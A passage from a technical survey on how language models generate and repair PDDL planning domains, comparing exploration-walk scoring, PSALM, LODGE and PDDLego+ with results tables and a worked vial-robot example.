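| Method | Reasoning effort | Sees the plans | F1 | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm of Lin and colleagues | – | Yes | 0.49 | 100% |
| GLM 5.2 | Default | No | 0.85 | 85% |
| GLM 5.2 | High | No | 0.87 | 82% |
| GLM 5.2 | Default | Yes | 0.78 | 82% |
| GLM 5.2 | High | Yes | 0.82 | 85% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Default | No | 0.80 | 69% |
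| DeepSeek V4 Pro | High | No | 0.69 | 65% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Default | Yes | 0.74 | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | High | Yes | 0.82 | 92% |

The best models matched the true repairs much more closely than the algorithm did but failed some of the tests. Newer models also did much better. Without plans and at default effort, the best model from 2025 had an F1 score of 0.53. Seeing the plans helped DeepSeek V4 Pro pass more tests, but it lowered GLM 5.2's F1 score at both effort levels. Bavandpour and Bercher suggest that reasoning about many long plans at once is too difficult or takes up too much of the model's context. On Freecell, which has the most plans, several smaller models exceeded their context limit.

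Within a single domain, the share of planted errors corrected can differ widely from the share of tests passed. On the card game Thoughtful, GLM 5.2 at high effort without plans corrected 60 percent of the errors and made no wrong edits, but its domain passed only 6 percent of the tests. The positive plans for that domain average 135 actions, so a single remaining error can make almost all of them fail. On Tidybot, with plans, GLM 5.2 corrected only a third of the errors, but its domain passed every test.

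These scores may be too optimistic for generated domains. Bavandpour and Bercher acknowledge that the original domains may have been in the models' training data, and each domain had only one run. The errors were random edits to human-written files, and such edits can look out of place. When a language model writes a domain, its errors tend to be plausible to that model, so it may be less likely to detect them when it checks the domain.

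Bavandpour and Bercher recommend combining the two methods, so that a language model ranks the possible edits and an algorithm guarantees that the result passes the tests. They have not yet built such a system for these domains. *Automated Repair of Totally-Ordered Hierarchical Task Network Domains via Context-Free Grammars*, by Lutalo and Bercher, combines a symbolic method with a language model for a different kind of domain, in which the planner breaks large tasks into smaller ones. Their method repairs missing actions and also relies on a plan that must be valid.

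### Who can supply the plans

In their experiments, Oswald et al. and Lin et al. took their tests from a reference domain. Someone who needs a generated domain has no reference domain, so the plans used as tests have to come from people, records or machines.

Reference plans are the easiest to find. A laboratory may have logs of past runs, or a technician may be able to list the steps of a routine job. The plan must use the generated domain's action names, and someone must also record the initial state. The method of Beriachvili and Bit-Monnot accepts plans with variables in place of some objects, such as "pick up some vial", and looks for a repair that makes at least one version of the plan work. On 440 plans of up to 15 actions, it found a smallest repair for all 440 when two thirds of the arguments were variables, and for 437 when all were. The best earlier method succeeded on 287 and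 202, respectively.

Forbidden plans are harder to collect because people who follow the rules leave no record of breaking them. Lin and colleagues have robots in mind, and a robot's failed action identifies the failure index. If the robot tries to pick up a second vial with a full gripper, the failure gives a forbidden plan for fault C. No robot failure will give one for fault D, because the gripper closes on an uncapped vial without difficulty. Only someone who knows the laboratory's rule can supply that plan. Instead of writing it themselves, they can read the planner's seven-step plan and object to step 1, which provides both the forbidden plan and its failure index.

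A program can also find forbidden plans if someone states the rule precisely, for instance as a goal that should be unreachable, so that any plan reaching it is forbidden. *Goal-constrained Planning Domain Model Verification of Safety Properties* (2018) argues that an action sequence that violates a safety property is a valid counterexample only if it also reaches the planner's goal, since a planner would never return one that doesn't. This restriction makes sense for a single problem, but when many problems share a domain, a sequence that violates the property without reaching one problem's goal can still reveal a fault that matters for another.

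Landmarks require the least from a person, who only has to know that each vial needs a cap at some point. Oswald and colleagues suggest that landmarks could therefore help non-experts generate domains. They plan to test this with users, but in their experiments a program derived all the landmarks from the reference domain.

A wrong test can damage a correct domain, whatever the test's source. Suppose a technician caps both vials by hand before a run, and the log records only the robot's seven actions. If someone uses the log as a reference plan and enters the vials as uncapped in the initial state, the plan fails at step 1 in the intended domain. The smallest change that makes the plan pass is to remove the cap requirement from `pick`, which introduces fault D.

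## Comparing executable action sequences with an environment

Reference plans and forbidden plans have to come from someone who knows what works and what does not. An environment that accepts some actions and rejects others can supply similar tests on its own. In 2024 Mahdavi and colleagues built a repair loop on this idea. Its basic unit is the *exploration walk*, a random sequence of executable actions, and the loop compares the generated domain with the environment in both directions:

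1. A program starts the environment in its initial state, picks one of the legal actions at random, executes it, and repeats. It then replays the walk in the generated domain and checks whether every action is applicable there.
2. The program samples a second walk from the generated domain in the same way and tries it in the environment.

If a walk sampled from the environment fails in the generated domain, the domain forbids too much. If a walk sampled from the generated domain fails in the environment, the domain allows too much. Unlike the plans behind HDE, the walks don't have to reach a goal, and they can be sampled without a PDDL description of the environment.

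### The exploration-walk score

Let $r_j(T)$ be the share of $T$-step walks from the environment, on problem $j$, that run to the end in the generated domain. The score for the first direction averages this share over $N$ problems and over all lengths up to $T_{max}$:

$$m_{E \to G} = \frac{1}{N \, T_{max}} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \sum_{T=1}^{T_{max}} r_j(T).$$

The score for the other direction, $m_{G \to E}$, swaps the roles of environment and generated domain. The exploration-walk score is the harmonic mean of the two:

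$$EW = \frac{2}{1/m_{E \to G} + 1/m_{G \to E}}.$$

If every environment walk runs in the generated domain but only a quarter of the generated walks run in the environment, the score is 2/(1 + 4) = 0.4. The ordinary average, which HDE uses, would be 0.625.

The difference matters most for a domain that permits every action. Suppose a model deletes every precondition from the vial domain. All environment walks run in it, so the first share is 1 and the ordinary average cannot fall below 0.5. But only four of the two-vial problem's 16 concrete actions are legal at the start, and a random sequence soon includes an illegal one. With walks of up to ten steps, the second share is about 0.03, which gives an ordinary average of 0.52 and a harmonic mean of 0.06. The harmonic mean of two shares is never more than twice the smaller one, so a high share in one direction cannot compensate for a low share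 in the other.

### What the walks expose in the vial domain

Suppose a simulator enforces the printed vial domain, including the rule about caps. The table gives exact values for the two-vial problem with walks of up to ten steps. (The printed domain lets the robot "move" from a room to the same room, and the calculation includes those moves.)

| Generated domain | Environment walks that run in it | Its walks that run in the environment | Score | Its shortest plan in the environment |
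|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault B: `drop` never frees the hand | 87% | 100% | 0.93 | No plan exists |
| Fault C: `pick` does not require a free hand | 100% | 96% | 0.98 | Fails |
| Fault D: `pick` does not require a cap | 100% | 43% | 0.60 | Fails |
| Fault E: `drop` requires a cap | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | Works |

Fault C is detected when a walk from the generated domain attempts a second pick while the robot is already holding a vial, because the environment rejects that action. The shortest such walk is cap, cap, pick, pick. Only one four-step walk in 120 follows this sequence, and only about 11 percent of ten-step walks include such a pick. The score is therefore close to perfect, even though every shortest plan in the faulty domain depends on the fault.

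Fault D is easier to expose because a third of the legal first actions in the faulty domain pick up an uncapped vial. This holds only if the environment is a simulator that enforces the rule. With the real gripper as the environment, the domain with fault D would score 1.00 and the printed domain 0.60.

The score leaves out some evidence that the method has already collected. The program finds the legal actions in a state by trying every action, which also shows which ones the environment rejects. After an environment walk begins with two caps and a pick, these trials show that the second pick is illegal. One environment walk in 30 begins this way, so comparing the full lists of legal actions would expose fault C more often than waiting for a generated walk to attempt the second pick. *Learning Safe Numeric Planning Action Models* (2023) uses such rejections to score learned preconditions.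 Its test data includes 200 random actions per problem, a quarter of them deliberately inapplicable.

### How the score guides repair

The loop receives descriptions of the setting and the task in plain language, the names of the objects, and each action's name and parameters. Mahdavi and colleagues tested three versions. The *tree*, which solved the most tasks, works as follows:

1. The model writes five drafts of the problem file.
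2. For each one, it writes ten drafts of the domain, starting from a template with empty preconditions and effects.
3. A program scores the ten drafts with exploration walks and keeps the best.
4. The program adds that draft to the conversation with a message about a failed walk, and the model writes ten new drafts. This continues for up to four rounds.
5. The loop returns the pair of files with the highest score from any round.

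A smaller version, the *chain*, keeps one problem draft and writes one domain draft per round. It produces at most four drafts of the domain, compared with 200 for the tree.

Drafts that are too broken for a walk get negative scores, from −1 if no first action is possible to −5 if the model changed nothing. An undeclared predicate, as in fault A, scores −2. If a draft scores exactly 1, the loop also runs a planner and tries the plan in the environment, stopping early if the plan works. The model edits the draft through two Python functions, one for predicates and one for a single action, because in early trials it tended to alter the action signatures when it rewrote the whole file.

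The message lists the walk up to its first failure and describes the state at that point in words. In a published example from Termes, a domain about a robot that climbs on the blocks it stacks, the walk has 16 actions. The robot places a block next to itself and then steps up onto it, but the draft domain does not allow this step. GPT-4 concluded that the step's precondition had the two heights in the wrong order, and the revised domain was correct. GPT-4 made this correction even though the message ended with the incorrect statement that the action "is not executable on the environment".

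The error probably came from the Termes description, which says that a robot moving up needs a destination one level *lower* than its starting point. The refinement loop corrected the error using feedback from the environment, which conflicted with the description. In *Extracting Verified Action Theories from Informal Specifications via Explanation-Guided Refinement*, Vasileiou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) object that the method assumes a correct description, needs a simulator, and reports what happened without identifying the rules responsible. The Termes result partly answers the first objection.

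An experiment by Vasileiou and colleagues suggests that the last point matters. They had GPT-5.2 write domains from deliberately corrupted descriptions, in 18 combinations of domain and degree of corruption, and tested each draft on ten tasks that should be solvable and ten that should not. When the feedback identified only the failed task, the model reached a fully correct domain in 3 of the 18 settings. When the feedback also included a minimal set of conflicting rules, it succeeded in 15. A failed walk provides an intermediate level of detail. It identifies an action and a state but not the faulty precondition or effect, which may belong to an earlier action. With fault B, for example, the walk stops at a `cap` or a `pick`, but the error is in `drop`. A drawback of Vasileiou and colleagues' method is that someone must know in advance which tasks are solvable.

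### The 2024 experiment

Mahdavi and colleagues tested the loop with GPT-4 on ten domains, including a modified version of Gripper that they wrote so that the model could not have seen it in training. They used one of each domain's ten problems to guide the repair and all ten for the final evaluation. The environments were simulators running reference domains. GPT-4 translated those domains into English descriptions, which were then corrected by hand. The descriptions spelled out preconditions and effects, which made the task easier than writing a domain from a general account.

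The table gives the best result from four runs with different random seeds.

| Domain | Chain: tasks solved | Chain: score | Tree: tasks solved | Tree: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barman | 0% | 0.93 | 0% | 1.00 |
| Childsnack | 0% | 0.57 | 0% | 1.00 |
| Driverlog | 0% | 0.05 | 0% | 0.05 |
| Floortile | 0% | 0.07 | 90% | 0.94 |
| Grippers | 10% | 0.39 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Grippers, modified | 30% | 0.35 | 70% | 0.72 |
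| Hiking | 0% | 1.00 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Miconic | 100% | 0.84 | 100% | 0.85 |
| Movie | 100% | 0.07 | 100% | 0.85 |
| Termes | 100% | 1.00 | 100% | 1.00 |
| **Average** | **34%** | **0.53** | **66%** | **0.84** |

GPT-4 solved 29 percent of the tasks when it reasoned step by step and wrote plans without PDDL. The third version of the loop, which sketched a domain before writing each problem file, solved 60 percent. It solved every task in the modified Grippers domain but none in Floortile.

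Taking the best of four runs makes the method look more reliable than it is. The paper reports how many seeds produced a correct domain, from four for Termes to one each for Floortile and the modified Grippers. In total, 17 of 40 runs succeeded, so a single run would have succeeded less than half the time.

The paper's introduction describes the 34 percent baseline as a single attempt without refinement, but its description of the experiment defines this baseline, the chain, as the same loop with one draft at a time. If the second description is right, both versions received feedback, and the improvement to 66 percent comes from writing more drafts and choosing among them by score. The experiment did not test writing 200 drafts without feedback from failed walks, so it does not show how much the feedback messages contributed.

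In Grippers, the chain failed because of one missing argument. Each robot has two grippers, and the model wrote `(free ?g)`, which records only that a gripper is free, while the reference uses `(free ?r ?g)`, which also records which robot it belongs to. The generated domain therefore let one robot pick up a ball with another robot's gripper. This error occurs often in random walks, which explains the score of 0.39.

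### High scores without solved tasks, and the reverse

The tree scored 1.00 on Barman and Childsnack but solved no tasks in either domain. The table reports the best of four runs, so a zero for tasks means that no run solved any, not even the one with the perfect score.

One reason is that a planner and a random walk test different parts of a domain. A planner searches for the most efficient way to the goal, so if a missing precondition opens a shortcut, the plan will probably use it. A random walk finds the shortcut only by chance. In Barman, where a robot mixes drinks, GPT-4 sometimes recorded that a container had been used but not for which drink. A random walk exposes this fault only if it happens to take a container, fill it, empty it and refill it with something else before cleaning it. A planner goes straight to that sequence because it saves a cleaning step. Fault C has the same effect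 on a smaller scale, with a score of 0.98 even though the plan fails.

Short walks also rarely get far into a long task. In Childsnack, the agent has to make a sandwich, put it on a tray, move the tray to a table and serve a child. A printed example has six portions of bread, six of filling and eight possible sandwiches, which gives 320 legal ways to make the first sandwich and fewer than ten other legal actions. Early steps therefore almost always make more sandwiches, and an error in the serving action is unlikely to appear. Averaging over walk lengths hides the error further. If it spoils 5 percent of the ten-step walks and none of the shorter ones, the share for that direction is still 0.995.

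A third possible cause is the problem file. Walks start from its initial state but don't use its goal, so a goal that specifies the wrong drink doesn't lower the score. Mahdavi and colleagues attribute most of the unsolved tasks in their otherwise successful domains to errors in the problem files.

Movie, a domain about fetching snacks and rewinding a film, shows the opposite pattern, since the chain solved every task but scored only 0.07. For the harmonic mean to be that low, at least one direction must have had a share of about 7 percent or less, so most walks in that direction failed within two steps. But each task needs only a few actions, and a domain can get those right and many others wrong. In the vial domain, for example, a draft that forbids capping the same vial twice still solves every task, but any walk that repeats a cap fails in it. GPT-4 could also solve all the Movie tasks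 without writing any PDDL, so solving them is weak evidence that the domain is correct.

Later work by another group confirms that the score only roughly predicts task success. *Learning Hierarchical Domain Models through Environment Interaction*, by Kienle, Alt and colleagues, used it to evaluate domains that GPT-4.1 mini wrote for six settings, averaging three runs. The method of Mahdavi and colleagues scored 0.99 on Logistics and solved 98 percent of the tasks. On a household domain it scored 0.20 and solved 3 percent. On four furniture-assembly settings it scored between 0.11 and 0.23, and in three of them it solved no tasks. The paper's own system, LODGE, did better on all five of the harder settings. It scored 0.69 on the household domain and 0.71 on assembling a round table, but solved 44 percent of the household tasks and all of the round-table tasks.

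### What the method assumes about the environment

Mahdavi and colleagues state that their loop needs the object names, the action signatures and a way to observe whether an action or plan succeeds. It must also be able to reset the environment, because every walk starts from the initial state. Their simulators met these conditions by design, but other environments may not.

**Names and signatures.** Software usually documents its functions and parameters, and a program can often list the existing objects. Objects that appear during a task are harder to represent because a PDDL problem has a fixed list of objects. In Childsnack, the sandwiches are named in advance and marked as not yet existing. A robot's skills also have known signatures, but a perception system has to connect each name to a physical object. The names must match exactly. If a robot is called `robot1` in the environment and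 Jarvis by the user, the model can't learn from a failed walk that the two are the same.

The method depends on observing whether an action can be executed, so it suits software functions that return an error for an illegal call. But some functions return no error for a pointless call, such as a request to delete a file that is already gone, and the walks then record the call as legal. The problem is worse for robots. *LODGE* (Kienle, Arenz and colleagues, 2025) points out that general-purpose skills for furniture assembly run in almost any state, so executability alone cannot reveal errors in the domain. A command to close the gripper may finish normally whether or not there is anything to grasp. For the vial robot, fault C remains hidden unless the controller reports that the robot's hand was already full.

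A robot's actions can also fail by chance. If each correct action has a 5 percent chance of failing, only 60 percent of ten-step walks from a perfect domain will finish. Averaged over lengths of one to ten steps, 76 percent finish, so even a perfect domain would score at most 0.87. A single failed walk could also lead the model to change a correct precondition.

Producing the messages requires information about the environment's state, not only about whether actions can be executed, because the messages describe that state in words. Mahdavi and colleagues generated a Python program for each domain that turned the simulator's facts into sentences. A software system can often report its state in a similar way, but a robot would have to infer the environment's state from its sensors.

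Finding the legal actions in a state by trying every action requires undoing each one that succeeds before trying the next. For the two-vial problem, a ten-step walk needs 160 trials. This is fast in a simulator, where scoring one domain on one problem took less than two minutes on a 64-core server. Software running in a sandbox can return to a saved copy, but sent e-mails and some payments cannot be undone. In a laboratory, someone has to put the vials back, and a random walk might break one.

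The program would do less work if it picked one of the 16 actions at random and picked again whenever the environment rejected it. The accepted actions would follow the same distribution as before, and nothing would have to be undone between steps. In the two-vial problem, this takes an average of three to eight attempts per step, provided that a rejected action leaves the state unchanged.

### Better exploration than uniform chance

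Mahdavi and colleagues acknowledge that uniform random walks may explore too little and too slowly. One remedy is to try random actions in the states that solution plans pass through, as *Action Model Learning with Guarantees* (2024) does to generate data. After three steps of the nine-step vial plan, the robot holds `v1` and the capped `v2` is still beside it. Trying to pick up `v2` in that state exposes fault C immediately. This approach requires a working plan, which a loop may not have in its early rounds.

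A language model can also propose which actions to try. In *Language Models can Infer Action Semantics for Symbolic Planners from Environment Feedback* (2024), the model suggests action sequences for a goal, and when the planner finds no complete plan, the model continues from its partial plans. However, language models do not reliably explore well. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) gave model agents 100 steps to explore three environments without a task and counted how many predefined places, objects and states they discovered. Coverage was poor, and shallow or repetitive exploration sometimes made the agents worse at later tasks.

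A more systematic approach selects actions whose outcome is uncertain. Jewett, Solow and Saisubramanian (2026), in *Learning Action Models with Conditional and Quantified Effects via Uncertainty-Guided Exploration*, do this without a language model. Their algorithm knows the predicates and the action parameters and maintains a set of competing hypotheses about each action's preconditions and effects. Each hypothesis has a probability, which falls when its predictions are wrong but never reaches zero, so one faulty observation cannot eliminate the truth. The algorithm prefers actions about which the hypotheses disagree, measured by the entropy of their combined prediction:

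$$H = -\sum_o p(o) \log_2 p(o),$$

where $p(o)$ is the total probability of the hypotheses that predict outcome $o$. Suppose two equally probable versions of the vial domain differ only in fault C. Both predict the same result for capping a vial, so the entropy is 0. For a second pick, one predicts success and the other failure, which gives an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum for two outcomes. Since the robot can attempt a second pick only after other steps, the algorithm simulates short sequences, adds up the entropy along each, and executes the first action of the best one.

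Jewett and colleagues tested the algorithm on six planning domains with a budget of 100 actions. The learned models solved at least 96 percent of the test tasks in five domains and 70 percent in the sixth. When the same algorithm learned from uniformly random actions, its models did much worse. Other learning methods also solved more tasks with the actively collected data than with random data, so the benefit comes at least partly from the choice of actions. On a real robot arm with about 5 percent noise, 250 actions were enough to solve all 15 test tasks.

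*A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) found that wider exploration in the training data had mixed effects on language models that write plans directly. Models trained on uniform random walks were better at ranking valid actions above invalid ones, while models trained on walks with enhanced exploration coped better with unfamiliar inputs.

The tree of Mahdavi and colleagues already produces ten domain drafts in each round. A repair loop could treat these drafts as the competing hypotheses and test actions that some allow and others forbid. But drafts from one model may share a mistake. If all ten lack the free-hand precondition, they all allow the second pick, so a loop that tests only disagreements would not select it. A uniform random walk of ten steps would still attempt it about one time in nine.

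## Learning from failed executions and observed state changes

An exploration walk shows whether a sequence of actions runs in an environment, but many environments return more detail. A plan validator prints the facts that each action adds and deletes, a text game gives the reason a door won't open, and a robot's camera records the scene before and after each movement. More detailed feedback can rule out more explanations for what happened.

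### What each kind of message rules out

Messages from an environment can contain up to four levels of detail:

1. whether the whole sequence succeeded
2. which step failed
3. which precondition did not hold at that step
4. the full state before and after every action

Faults B and C show how much each level adds. Under fault C, where `pick` does not require a free hand, the planner returns a seven-step plan in which the robot picks up both vials before it crosses to the other room. The environment rejects step 4, the second pick. Under fault B, where `drop` never frees the hand, the planner finds no plan for two vials, so something else has to propose a sequence. If a language model proposes the correct nine-step plan, every step runs, although the generated domain forbids step 7.

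The table counts the single edits (atomic repairs) that would make the generated domain agree with what the environment reported.

| What the environment reports | Fault C, seven-step plan | Fault B, nine-step plan |
|---|---|---|
| Success or failure | 29 | 5 |
| Also the failing step | 2 | 5 |
| Also the unmet precondition | 1 | 5 |
| Also the states | 1 | 1 |

For fault C, the failing step leaves the same two possible edits as the forbidden plan did: adding the missing precondition to `pick`, or adding an effect to `pick` that takes the robot out of the room. A message that names `(hand-free)` rules out the missing effect. More generally, if the message names a fact that the domain does not require for the failed action, that fact is a missing precondition. If the domain already requires the fact, and the fact should hold according to the domain, the error is in an earlier action's effects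 or in the initial state, and the fact's name alone is not enough to locate it.

For fault B, the second and third levels add no information because no step fails. If the robot tried to pick up two vials in a row and the second pickup failed, that failure would rule out three of the five edits and leave either `drop` or `move` as the action that frees the hand. The observed states show that it is `drop`, since the hand is still occupied after the robot moves to room B and free after it drops the vial.

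Observed states can also help identify a precondition when the feedback doesn't name it. Under fault C, the first pick succeeds and the second fails. Of the facts that could be preconditions of `pick`, only `(hand-free)` is true before the first pick and false before the second.

### Why the planner's own plans give one-sided evidence

The simplest way to get such messages is to run the planner on the generated domain and execute the plan it returns. This works well for over-permissive faults, because the planner tends to take the shortcuts they allow and the environment then rejects the plan. But execution tests only the actions in that plan. In the one-vial problem, the robot never attempts a second pick, so fault C goes undetected.

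Over-restrictive faults in a generated domain rule out plans that would work. An unnecessary precondition cannot make a plan fail, because any plan from the domain already satisfies it. If another plan exists, the robot follows it and reaches the goal, perhaps in more steps; otherwise, the planner returns no plan and the robot has nothing to execute.

Comparing states exposes some of these faults. With fault B, the four-step plan for one vial works, but the state after `drop` contains `(hand-free)`, which the domain did not predict. A loop could add the missing effect even though nothing failed. The same comparison misses fault E, where `drop` requires a cap, because the robot only drops capped vials. Finding an unnecessary precondition requires attempting the action in a state where the generated domain forbids it.

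The planner's tendency to find shortcuts can also hinder learning. Kienle and colleagues tested their system LODGE on 21 logistics tasks with GPT-4.1-mini, without a description of the domain. It solved 20 tasks when the language model wrote the plans and 15 when the prompt also contained the planner's plan. They note that a planner may exploit a flaw in the domain that a language model would not. With the weaker GPT-4o-mini, which did receive a description, LODGE solved 7 tasks with the planner's plans and 1 without them, because the model's own plans were poor.

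### PSALM: learning from named preconditions

*Language Models can Infer Action Semantics for Symbolic Planners from Environment Feedback* describes PSALM, a system that learns preconditions and effects from very detailed messages. It starts with the predicates, the names and parameters of the actions, and one correct problem file. It then repeats these steps:

1. PSALM samples a domain from its current beliefs and gives the planner Fast Downward 30 seconds to find a plan.
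2. If there is a plan, the environment executes it. PSALM stops if the plan reaches the goal.
3. If there is no plan, GPT-4-Turbo receives up to three of the planner's longest partial plans, chooses one and extends it. A program checks the first ten actions against the sampled domain. If the domain forbids one, the program replaces the sequence from there on with random actions that the domain allows.
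4. The environment runs the sequence until an action fails, reports what happened, and returns to the initial state.
5. A rule-based parser extracts the observed effects and the unmet precondition from the report. GPT-4-Turbo also proposes preconditions and effects for each action.
6. PSALM updates its beliefs.

The belief in a statement, such as "`pick` requires a free hand", is the probability that the next sampled domain includes it. A new statement starts at 1. After that,

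$$p_{t+1} = \gamma\, p_t + (1-\gamma)\, x_{t+1},$$

where $x_{t+1}$ is 1 if the latest inference includes the statement and 0 if it does not. For statements that come only from the language model, $\gamma$ is 0.8. For statements that the parser has confirmed, $\gamma$ is 1, so they never fade.

This forgetting matters because the check in step 3 mostly keeps PSALM from trying actions that the sampled domain forbids. A prompt published with the paper includes PSALM's wrong guess for `move-up` in Termes, a domain in which a robot climbs on blocks. The guess required each of two heights to be one level above the other, which is impossible, so the robot would never climb and no failure could correct the guess. But if the language model stops repeating a wrong condition, the belief in it falls to 0.51 after three updates, and about half of the sampled domains leave it out.

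### What PSALM's perfect score means

PSALM learned each of seven domains from one task and was then tested on 20 tasks per domain. It recovered 100 percent of the reference preconditions and effects and solved every task. Depending on the domain, GPT-4-Turbo without feedback recovered 41 to 70 percent, and the 2024 method of Oswald and colleagues recovered 58 to 80 percent. Both failed every task in six domains and solved 5 percent of tasks in the seventh, so even 80 percent recovery was not enough for reliable planning.

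PSALM's environment was unusually informative because it was the validator VAL running the reference domain, and its messages identified an unmet precondition of the failed action. For example, when the Termes robot tried to place a block on its own square, VAL returned advice to set `(neighbor pos-1-2 pos-1-2)` to true, which is a precondition from the reference domain with the positions filled in. Each failure therefore revealed part of the domain to be learned, and each successful action revealed its effects.

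The accuracy measure is also lenient. It divides the number of correctly predicted conditions by the number of conditions in the reference, so extra preconditions do not lower it. A domain with fault E would still score 100 percent. Extra conditions could also have been present without preventing planning on the solved tasks.

The stopping rule made the choice of training task important. The PSALM paper acknowledges that reaching the goal does not imply a correct domain, so in each domain the experiment used the first task that required every action. An additional test on Storage, a domain about moving crates with hoists, started with easier tasks. PSALM reached the first task's goal after 13 actions, having learned 78.9 percent of the conditions. The second task raised this to 81.6 percent, and only the third, which uses every action, produced the rest. The paper regards the ability to succeed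 without learning the whole domain as a benefit. That is true for someone who only needs that task done, but someone who wants to reuse the domain would have no warning that about a fifth of its conditions were missing.

A task that uses every action may still not expose every fault. The one-vial problem needs all four actions of the vial domain, yet a domain with fault C solves it. PSALM would stop with this faulty domain unless the language model had guessed the missing precondition or an earlier attempt had failed because of it.

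PSALM executed more actions in every domain when random action sequences replaced the language model's. It still reached 100 percent accuracy when either the parser or the language model's inferences were removed, but it was more efficient with both. The parser mattered more in three domains and the language model in the other four. Without the check on the first ten actions, PSALM needed about 1.4 times as many actions on average.

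Removing the error messages hurt PSALM's performance more. It could still learn Grippers, which has three actions, but needed seven times as many steps, and it no longer recovered the whole Termes domain. Without them, the language model could not reliably infer why an action had failed.

### Systems that start with less

Three later systems each give up some of PSALM's advantages:

| | PSALM | PSALM-V | LODGE | PDDLego+ |
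|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicates | Given | Given | Some given, others invented | Invented |
| Initial state | Given | Inferred from images | Observed | Inferred from text |
| Whole state observable | Yes | Not in every setting | Yes | No |
| Explanation of a failed action | Names a precondition | Guessed by a language model | Compares predicted and observed facts | A sentence from the game |

All four still receive the names and parameters of the available actions or skills.

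*PSALM-V* (Zhu, Chai and colleagues, 2025) extends PSALM to visual settings that supply no error messages. When an action changes nothing, GPT-4o guesses which precondition was unmet, and a second prompt uses that guess to revise the domain. The main test was ALFRED, a simulated household that the agent has to explore. PSALM-V solved 74 percent of the tasks, compared with 60 percent for RoboGPT, the best earlier system, and 37 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet writing plans directly. Its domains had an F1 score of 91 percent. F1 is stricter than the measure used for PSALM because extra conditions lower it. Domains that GPT-4o and Claude wrote in one attempt scored 71 and 76 percent and solved no tasks.

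On two simpler games, PSALM-V recovered the whole domain and won every time, but GPT-4o also won every time without writing a domain. Those wins are weak evidence for the method. The ablations are more informative:

| Version | ALFRED: F1 | ALFRED: actions executed | RTFM game: F1 | RTFM game: actions executed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 91% | 158 | 100% | 135 |
| No check of sequences against the domain | 76% | 151 | 100% | 306 |
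| No guessed error messages | 64% | 241 | 91% | 1,097 |
| No check of the problem file | 65% | 287 | 91% | 928 |

Guessed explanations recover much of what named preconditions provided in PSALM. They are less dependable, since GPT-4o can guess wrong where VAL could not.

For each step of a plan in LODGE, Kienle and colleagues test whether the action's preconditions hold in the observed state, execute the corresponding robot skill, and compare the predicted effects with the observed ones. These checks help in furniture assembly, where checking only whether a skill runs reveals little. Small programs called classifiers compute whether each predicate is true from the simulator's state.

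The papers on the system's two versions describe the comparison differently. In the 2025 version, the predicted and observed effects must be equal. In the shorter paper on a later version, Kienle and colleagues require only that the predicted effects hold after the action. The faulty `drop` in fault B passes the later test because all its predicted effects occur, but it fails the earlier one because the hand also becomes free, which it does not predict.

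LODGE also divides a domain into levels. The language model first writes a few abstract actions and later breaks each one into smaller actions with a domain of their own. LODGE then checks that the smaller actions together have the same effects as the abstract one, as they should. Suppose the only listed effect of an abstract action for picking up an object is that the robot holds it, while the smaller actions also close the gripper. If the next abstract action needs an open gripper, the plan looks valid at the upper level but fails in execution. When LODGE detects such a difference, it asks the language model to add the missing effect to the abstract action.

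The next table again compares LODGE with the method of Mahdavi and colleagues, and adds the method of Guan and colleagues without its human corrections. Each cell contains the exploration-walk score and the share of tasks solved.

| Setting | Guan and colleagues | Mahdavi and colleagues | LODGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistics | 0.90 / 68% | 0.99 / 98% | 1.00 / 100% |
| Household | 0.06 / 0% | 0.20 / 3% | 0.69 / 44% |
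| Lamp | 0.26 / 6% | 0.23 / 17% | 0.78 / 81% |
| Round table | 0.21 / 15% | 0.11 / 0% | 0.71 / 100% |
| Square table | 0.16 / 0% | 0.20 / 0% | 0.53 / 20% |
| Stool and desk | 0.11 / 0% | 0.16 / 0% | 0.52 / 14% |

Some of LODGE's advantage may come from how it learns. On the logistics and household tasks, it keeps refining its domain from one task to the next, with up to ten environment interactions per task. For the round table, it starts from the domain it learned on the lamp, and for the stool and desk, it starts from the one it learned on the square table.

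Feedback can also help without a domain. In the 2025 experiments, a language model that corrected its plans directly after simulator errors solved 13 of 24 household tasks, the same number as LODGE, though LODGE also produced a domain it could reuse. On logistics tasks, direct correction solved 17 of 21, while LODGE solved 20.

*Iterative Formalization and Planning in Partially Observable Environments* (Gong, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presents PDDLego+, a method for text games in which the agent sees one place at a time. Its predecessor, *PDDLEGO* (2024), required a finished domain file and a known structure of subgoals. In PDDLego+, the language model writes both the domain and problem files and chooses an intermediate goal, such as reaching an unexplored room. An inner loop repairs the files when the planner fails, and an outer loop repairs them when the game rejects an action. After a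 successful plan, the model adds the new observations to the files and continues.

With o3-mini, PDDLego+ succeeded in 86 percent of 100 trials of CoinCollector, a search through up to 11 rooms, and in 38 percent of trials of the household game ALFWorld. Without repair, the success rates were 49 and 3 percent, and when the model chose actions directly, they were 52 and 5 percent. The method needs messages such as "You cannot go there; door is closed", and Gong and colleagues state that uninformative messages would not be enough.

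Their study also gives direct evidence about stopping at the goal. They took ten domain files from successful CoinCollector runs and reused them unchanged for new tasks. Three were complete, and the other seven had solved their original task despite a fault. Five of the faulty files lacked the starting room in the action that opens a door, and two lacked a condition about closed doors in `move`. The complete domains succeeded in 20 of 30 new trials, and the faulty ones in 28 of 70.

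### When the domain is not to blame

When a system has to infer the initial state, a failed action may not indicate an error in the domain. Suppose the vial domain is correct, but a camera places `v2` in room A when it is actually in room B. The robot caps `v1` and then fails to cap `v2`. If the environment reports only the failing step, two single edits to the domain fit the evidence: one makes capping occupy the hand, and the other makes it take the robot out of the room. Both are wrong, and either would stop the robot from ever picking up a vial it had capped. If the environment also reports `(vial-at v2 room-a)` as the unmet precondition, no single edit to the domain fits, because capping `v1` cannot move `v2`, so the error must be in the initial state.

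PSALM never faced this problem because its initial state was correct. In the other systems, mistakes about the state are common. Gong and colleagues examined 27 unresolved errors from failed ALFWorld trials. About a third were syntax or type errors, and another third were wrong preconditions or effects. The rest, which they call the dominant group, were content errors in the problem file. In one case, the model recorded a wine bottle in a cabinet although it had never observed one. A planner will then send the agent to fetch the bottle, and the failure can look like a fault in the pick-up action. PDDLego+ gives the model the error message and the domain and problem files, and the model chooses which file to change.

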